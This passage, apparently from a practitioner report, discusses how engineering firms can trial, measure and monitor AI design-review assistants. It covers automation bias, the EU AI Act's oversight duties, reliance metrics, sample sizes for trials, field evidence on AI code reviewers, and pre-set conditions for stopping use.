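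For the two most demanding categories of check in the British standard for major roads and bridges, the guidance also requires the designer to record which language model they used and bars the checker from using the same model or any tool built on it. Many company tools are built on the same few commercial models, so two tools with different names may not be independent. Even different models may miss the same problems. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different suppliers.

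These rules suggest using the assistant mainly before the designer issues the work, as one WirelessCar participant also proposed. The designer can then correct what the assistant finds, and the checker starts the review without any flags. Most of the remaining defects will be ones the assistant missed, so running it again would add little, and the checker's own search matters more.

Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* says that sign-off is a personal responsibility engineers can't delegate to a tool, and that they should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. For uses that affect design decisions, safety or compliance, it calls for formal verification, traceable sources and an independent review. In guidance current to July 2025, Engineering New Zealand accepts using AI to look for overlooked load combinations or code clauses, but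 not to sign off work or replace peer review. It says engineers remain liable for their decisions and must verify all key outputs and record in the project files where and how they used AI.

An engineer who signs after checking only the flags would fall short of this guidance, because the signature covers the whole design.

### When Article 14 of the EU AI Act would apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

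Most design review assistants would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. Those uses include education, asylum, criminal proceedings and safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure. An assistant that checks drawings in an office is normally neither part of the finished product nor involved in running the infrastructure. That could change if the same software also controlled equipment or made decisions for a public authority, so a firm in that position needs legal advice.

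Article 14 does not yet apply even to high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and the remaining high-risk deadlines to August 2028, but did not change the human oversight requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

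Laux and Ruschemeier expect some suppliers to treat the duty as met once they add a notice about automation bias. They argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, and that users share the duty where they control the causes, such as workload. They also point out that a single bad decision rarely proves bias, so experts would have to examine the conditions of the review, including when people made their decisions. A firm that logs when the engineer recorded each finding and when the software released the flags would have that evidence of timing, whether or not the Act applies to its assistant.

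## Testing engineers and assistant together, and watching them in use

Nobody has tested the combination of flag wording and review order described so far on practising engineers, so a firm should run its own trial before relying on it and keep watching for problems afterwards.

Trials can reveal harms that a tool's designers did not expect. Meta built a tool that writes code patches in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial in which reviewers who saw the patches spent significantly longer looking at each change, and the changes took longer to close. Meta then collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, and the slowdown disappeared.

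### A trial that could show harm

An assistant can do harm by drawing engineers' attention away from defects it hasn't flagged or by persuading them to change sound items. A trial therefore needs some unflagged defects, to test whether engineers have stopped searching, and some wrong flags, to test whether they make needless changes. It also needs a group of engineers who work without the assistant, to show how many of the unflagged defects engineers would have found anyway.

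Suppose the assistant has a recall of 60% and a precision of about 40%. Testers could give each engineer packages with 15 planted defects, of which the assistant flags 9 and misses 6, along with 14 wrong flags. They would run the assistant once and save its output, so everyone who sees flags sees the same ones. The 6 unflagged defects should be ones the assistant really missed, because defects left unflagged by deleting correct flags may be easier to find.

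The testers then assign engineers at random to three groups, or arms:

- Engineers in one arm have no assistant.
- Engineers in another see the flags alone, each with its claim, location and evidence.
- The rest see the same flags and evidence with the proposed uncertainty display, which adds the observed frequency, the severity, the source of doubt, the next check and the summary of unflagged items.

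Everyone has the same packages and deadline, and both arms with flags follow the review order that the firm plans to use. Assessors judge each finding without knowing which arm the report came from. Engineers shouldn't know how many defects to expect. They will probably still search harder than usual because they know they are in a trial, so the trial may understate complacency in daily work.

The mix of flags in a trial should also resemble the mix in daily work. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue with the help of two AI models, one of which had been trained on too many dengue cases. People were worse at matching their reliance on that model to its accuracy. A trial dominated by one type of flag could likewise give a misleading picture of how engineers treat the other types.

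### What to count

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Serious defects found | Share of all serious planted defects in the engineer's final report |
| Unflagged defects found | Share of the 6 defects that the assistant missed, using the same 6 in every arm |
| Wrong flags accepted | Share of the 14 wrong flags that the engineer accepts, compared with how often unaided engineers report the same sound items |
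| Right flags rejected | Share of the 9 right flags that the engineer dismisses |
| Time | Total hours, and hours spent on unflagged items |
| Engineer's calibration | Brier score of the engineer's own probability for each flag, and the gap between the estimated and true number of serious defects left |

Measuring only the total number of defects found is not enough, because the total can rise while engineers find fewer serious defects. Suppose unaided engineers find half of the 15 defects, or 7.5. With flags, they confirm 8 of the 9 flagged defects but find only 35% of the other 6, for a total of about 10. They find more defects overall but overlook more of the unflagged ones. If 4 of the 5 serious defects are unflagged, engineers with flags find about 2.3 serious defects on average, compared with 2.5 for engineers without them.

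An estimate of how many serious defects remain is more informative than a general confidence rating, which hardly varied among Tufano and colleagues' developers.

### Why trust ratings and acceptance rates are not enough

Higher trust can reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, made a final decision and then learned the right answer. After each case, they rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. If a new display raises engineers' trust, they may reject fewer right flags but also accept more wrong ones, and researchers can't tell from the trust rating which change matters more.

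Acceptance rates also don't show whether engineers accepted the right flags. An engineer who accepts all 9 right flags and none of the 14 wrong ones has an acceptance rate of 9 out of 23, or 39%, and so does an engineer who accepts 5 right flags and 4 wrong ones. The rate also leaves out the 6 defects that the assistant didn't flag.

### What the usual reliance measures leave out

Researchers have several ways to measure over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to separate good reliance from bad. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance as such.

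| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the AI's | Whether the AI was right, and whether the person already agreed with it |
| Switching | How often people change their answer after seeing the AI's | Whether the change was for the better |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the AI's | Whether the move was for the better |
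| Over- and under-reliance from final answers | How often the final answer is wrong after wrong advice, and after right advice | What the person would have answered alone |
| Relative self-reliance | How often people keep a right first answer against wrong advice | Cases where the person was wrong at first |
| Relative AI reliance | How often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice | Cases where the person was right at first |

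The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In Chen, Luo and Sra's experiment on meals for people with diabetes, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer, so two of these calculations can be done on the same results.

| Calculation | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All final answers | 358 of 486 (74%) | 343 of 1,674 (20%) |
| Only cases where one of the two was right at first | 94 of 203 (46%) | 281 of 481 (58%) |

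When only the person or only the AI was right at first, people more often failed to take right advice than gave in to wrong advice. The final answers alone made over-reliance look like the main problem, but 264 of those 358 wrong answers came from people who had also been wrong before they saw the AI's answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of contradiction by separating reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the meals experiment, participants did worse than if they had always taken the AI's answer, and they were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Following it more often would therefore have improved their accuracy, despite the 74% figure for over-reliance.

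Guo and colleagues measure both losses by the benefit or harm of each decision. This suits design review, where rejecting a correct flag about a weak connection does far more harm than accepting a wrong flag about a sheet number.

Most of these measures require recording the person's own answer before they see the assistant's, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. But asking for an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, so if the firm plans to show flags at the start, adding this step would change the process being tested. The firm can instead compare results with those from the arm without an assistant, though only for groups of engineers, not for each decision.

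The measures also require an answer from the AI that the person can accept or reject. An unflagged defect gives the engineer no such answer, so the trial has to count these defects separately. Flags can also be partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring acceptance of each component of a language model's output separately. For each flag, the form should record separately whether the engineer agreed that the defect exists and whether they accepted the proposed fix.

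### How many engineers the trial needs

Suppose unaided engineers find 50% of the unflagged defects, and the firm wants to detect a fall to 35% among engineers who see flags. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of observations per arm is then

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166.

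The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power.

Each observation is one engineer's success or failure in finding one defect. Observations from the same engineer are correlated because some engineers are more thorough than others. With 6 unflagged defects per engineer and a correlation of 0.2, the number of observations needed grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each arm therefore needs about 333 observations, or 56 engineers, for a total of 168 engineers across the three arms.

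The correlation is a guess until the firm runs a pilot. If it is 0.4, each arm would need 84 engineers. Giving each engineer more work is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. Doubling the unflagged defects to 12 per engineer only reduces the requirement from 56 engineers per arm to 45. The defects should also vary between engineers, because a trial in which everyone reviews the same 6 gives only weak evidence about other defects, however precise its result for those 6. Testers can prepare several sets of packages and use an analysis that allows for differences between defects as well as between engineers.

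The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had an average of 309 participants, but 20 of the experiments used novices. Experiments with specialists are usually much smaller. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers in total, and Srinivasan and Thomason had 20 doctors per condition. Each doctor was given 30 cases, but only some could reveal over-reliance. The AI was wrong in 29% of cases, and doctors working without it were right in 74%. If their errors were unrelated, each doctor would see only about six cases where the AI was wrong and the doctor would have been right without it.

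A trial with 56 engineers per arm could show that flags do harm but still be too small to show that the uncertainty display reduces it. If the display recovers half of the loss, raising the share of unflagged defects found from 35% to 42.5%, detecting the improvement would take about 220 engineers per arm.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove safety either. Suppose engineers find 50% of the unflagged defects without flags and 47% with them. With 56 engineers per arm, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 8. The firm should decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate, and adopt the assistant only if the interval excludes anything worse. To rule out a loss of 10 points if the flags actually make no difference, the firm would need about 131 engineers per arm.

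Few firms have that many engineers in one discipline. Several firms could pool their results, or each engineer could work in all three arms, with different packages in a random order. The second design removes stable differences in skill from the comparison. If those differences explained the whole correlation of 0.2, about 23 engineers would be enough in theory. But Tufano and colleagues used this kind of design, and the interval around their main result still ran from half the odds of finding an issue to double. With that much uncertainty, an experiment would reliably detect only a fall at least as large as from 50% to about 27%. Engineers may also carry habits from one arm into the next, so the firm should treat 23 as a minimum.

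### How developers respond to AI reviewers in daily use

Trials last days, but a firm may use an assistant for years. The most detailed field evidence comes from software. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects from September 2023 to September 2025. They read 297 of the 31,073 developer replies themselves, then had GPT-5.1 classify the rest.

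| Developer's response | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Started a discussion | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected: not a real problem | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected: deliberate trade-off | 4,141 | 13.3% |
| Rejected: developer's preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected: outside the scope of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |
| Rejected: already dealt with | 822 | 2.6% |

Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, but not all of these were wrong. Lin and colleagues describe the rejected comments that conflicted with a trade-off or preference as technically valid. Together with the accepted comments, they make up 60% of the total. If a firm counted only accepted flags as right, a design review assistant with the same record would tell engineers that about 4 in 10 such flags were right, when the better figure might be 6 in 10.

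The bigger problem is that developers replied to only 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit made in these projects. Some developers may have fixed the problem without replying, and others may have ignored the comment, so developers could have accepted anywhere from 3% to 94% of all the comments.

The acceptance rate among comments with replies rose by about half a percentage point a month, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the tool improved. It probably did, but developers could also have started checking its comments less carefully, and the replies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

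Counting closed comments gives very different results. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved. Across 54,713 comments in Python projects, the resolution rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. The label was unreliable even for comments that stayed open. Developers had accepted 114 of a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a code change that the developer could apply directly, so a high rate may partly reflect convenience.

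Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, and proposed using them as a filter. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it picked out were rejected, for an F1 score of 76%. If the test comments had the usual 56.3% rejection rate, predicting that developers would reject every comment would score 72%. At that rate, the filter would also hide about half of the comments that developers did not reject. In design review, such a filter could remove correct flags that engineers find inconvenient.

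### Recording why engineers dismiss flags

A dismissal is useful for calibration only if the firm knows the reason. A short list on the form is enough:

- The design is sound, because the assistant misread it, applied the wrong rule or lacked information.
- Someone has already fixed the defect.
- The departure from the rule is deliberate, and the engineer names the approval.
- The defect is real but too minor to fix.
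- The engineer will deal with it later.

Only the first reason shows that the flag was wrong. For deliberate departures, the firm should decide in advance whether a flag counts as right, and apply the same rule when it calculates the frequencies it shows. A postponed item stays open. Cynthia and colleagues found 25 comments in their sample that developers had put off, and for 21 of them the developers didn't name a later change that would include the fix.

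Firms will want to use these reasons to improve the assistant. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of surveyed developers said they fed human feedback from reviews back into the AI's instructions or context. But changing the instructions can alter what the assistant flags as much as changing the model can, so the firm should treat the changed instructions as a new version and repeat the recalibration tests on past packages, as it would after a change of model or standard.

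### Following a defect after the comment closes

A closed flag doesn't prove that the defect is gone, and a repaired defect can return. Suppose an engineer corrects a connection detail from six bolts to eight to match the schedule. Two revisions later, someone changes the schedule to ten, which makes the drawing wrong again while the flag stays closed.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested ways of tracking whether review concerns had been resolved, using 441 concerns in artificial histories of small programs. One rule treated a concern as resolved once the commented lines had changed, which was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Another policy stopped checking after the first successful test, so it missed every problem that came back.

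Alenezi's own method records which parts of the program each test depends on and repeats the test when any of them changes. It detected 80% of the returning problems with 34% fewer test runs than checking every revision, and gave the same verdicts. The remaining misses came from tests that did not cover the whole problem. The same principle applies to drawings, though the percentages won't carry over because these were simple programs with exact tests. A closed flag on the bolts should list the detail and the schedule, with their revisions, and the software should reopen the flag when either changes.

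Some defects will appear only during construction or operation. For each one, an engineer should look up how the assistant and the reviewers treated the item.

| What the review record shows | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|
| The assistant flagged the defect and the engineer dismissed it | The flag's evidence, or the time available to check it |
| The assistant marked the item "nothing found" | The assistant's reading, its rule or the cut-off for clearing |
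| The assistant handed the item back or never checked it | The engineer's own inspection |
| The engineer introduced the defect while acting on a flag | The flag, the proposed fix or the check of the revised design |

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for similar studies that link evidence from code reviews to defects found later. In construction, a defect may take years to appear, and by then the firm may have replaced the model. The firm should keep the original flags, statuses, settings and model version with the project records. It can then run the current assistant on the old package to see whether the assistant would still miss the defect.

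### Signs that engineers are searching less

Sign-off records can look normal while reviewers contribute less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. For changes made without AI, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early-2024 level by June 2026, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Better code, or AI reviewers that raised the same points first, could explain some of the fall.

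A design firm can track how many defects engineers report that the assistant did not flag. If that number drops, the assistant may be missing fewer defects, or the engineers may be searching less. An audit of unflagged items can distinguish the two, because it will find more defects only if engineers are overlooking them.

Engineers may also lose the skill to review without help. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests, but it tries this only in a simulation. Once a year, a firm could ask 20 engineers to review packages with 6 planted defects each, without the assistant. If results from the same engineer had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error on the share of defects found would be about 13 points.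 A single round would reveal only a large decline and would be much too imprecise for judging one engineer.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a project depends on the assistant, managers have a reason to explain away bad results. So before the launch, the firm should write down which results will lead it to stop each use of the assistant. The numbers below are examples for the assistant described earlier, where about 1% of the items it clears have defects.

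| Result | What stops |
|---|---|
| 4 or more defects in a quarterly audit of 120 cleared items | Clearing items of the affected types |
| One serious defect found later in a cleared item | Clearing items of that type until engineers know the cause |
| Fewer than 50 right among 100 flags shown as "about 6 in 10" | Showing that frequency |
| A new model, new instructions or a new edition of a standard | Clearing items and showing frequencies until the firm has repeated its tests |
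| A trial result worse than the tolerated loss of unflagged defects | Showing flags before engineers have done their own search |

If the true defect rate among cleared items is still 1%, an audit of 120 will find 4 or more defects about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will do so about 86% of the time. These figures assume that the items are independent and that the auditor recognises every defect. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 13% with four audits and about a third with twelve, so a firm that audits monthly needs a stricter rule.

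Introducing the assistant gradually limits the damage it can do before a stop condition takes effect. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta introduced automatic review of low-risk code changes in stages, and that the system has reviewed more than 535,000 of them. A design firm could begin by letting the assistant clear only items whose failures would be cheap to correct, then add other types one at a time as the audits accumulate.

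Someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule should have the authority to stop the assistant. Engineers then have to review the items it would have cleared, so the plan needs hours for that work. In the 400-item example, inspecting the 300 cleared items would take 150 hours. If the firm can't find that time at short notice, the project team will be under pressure to ignore the stop condition.
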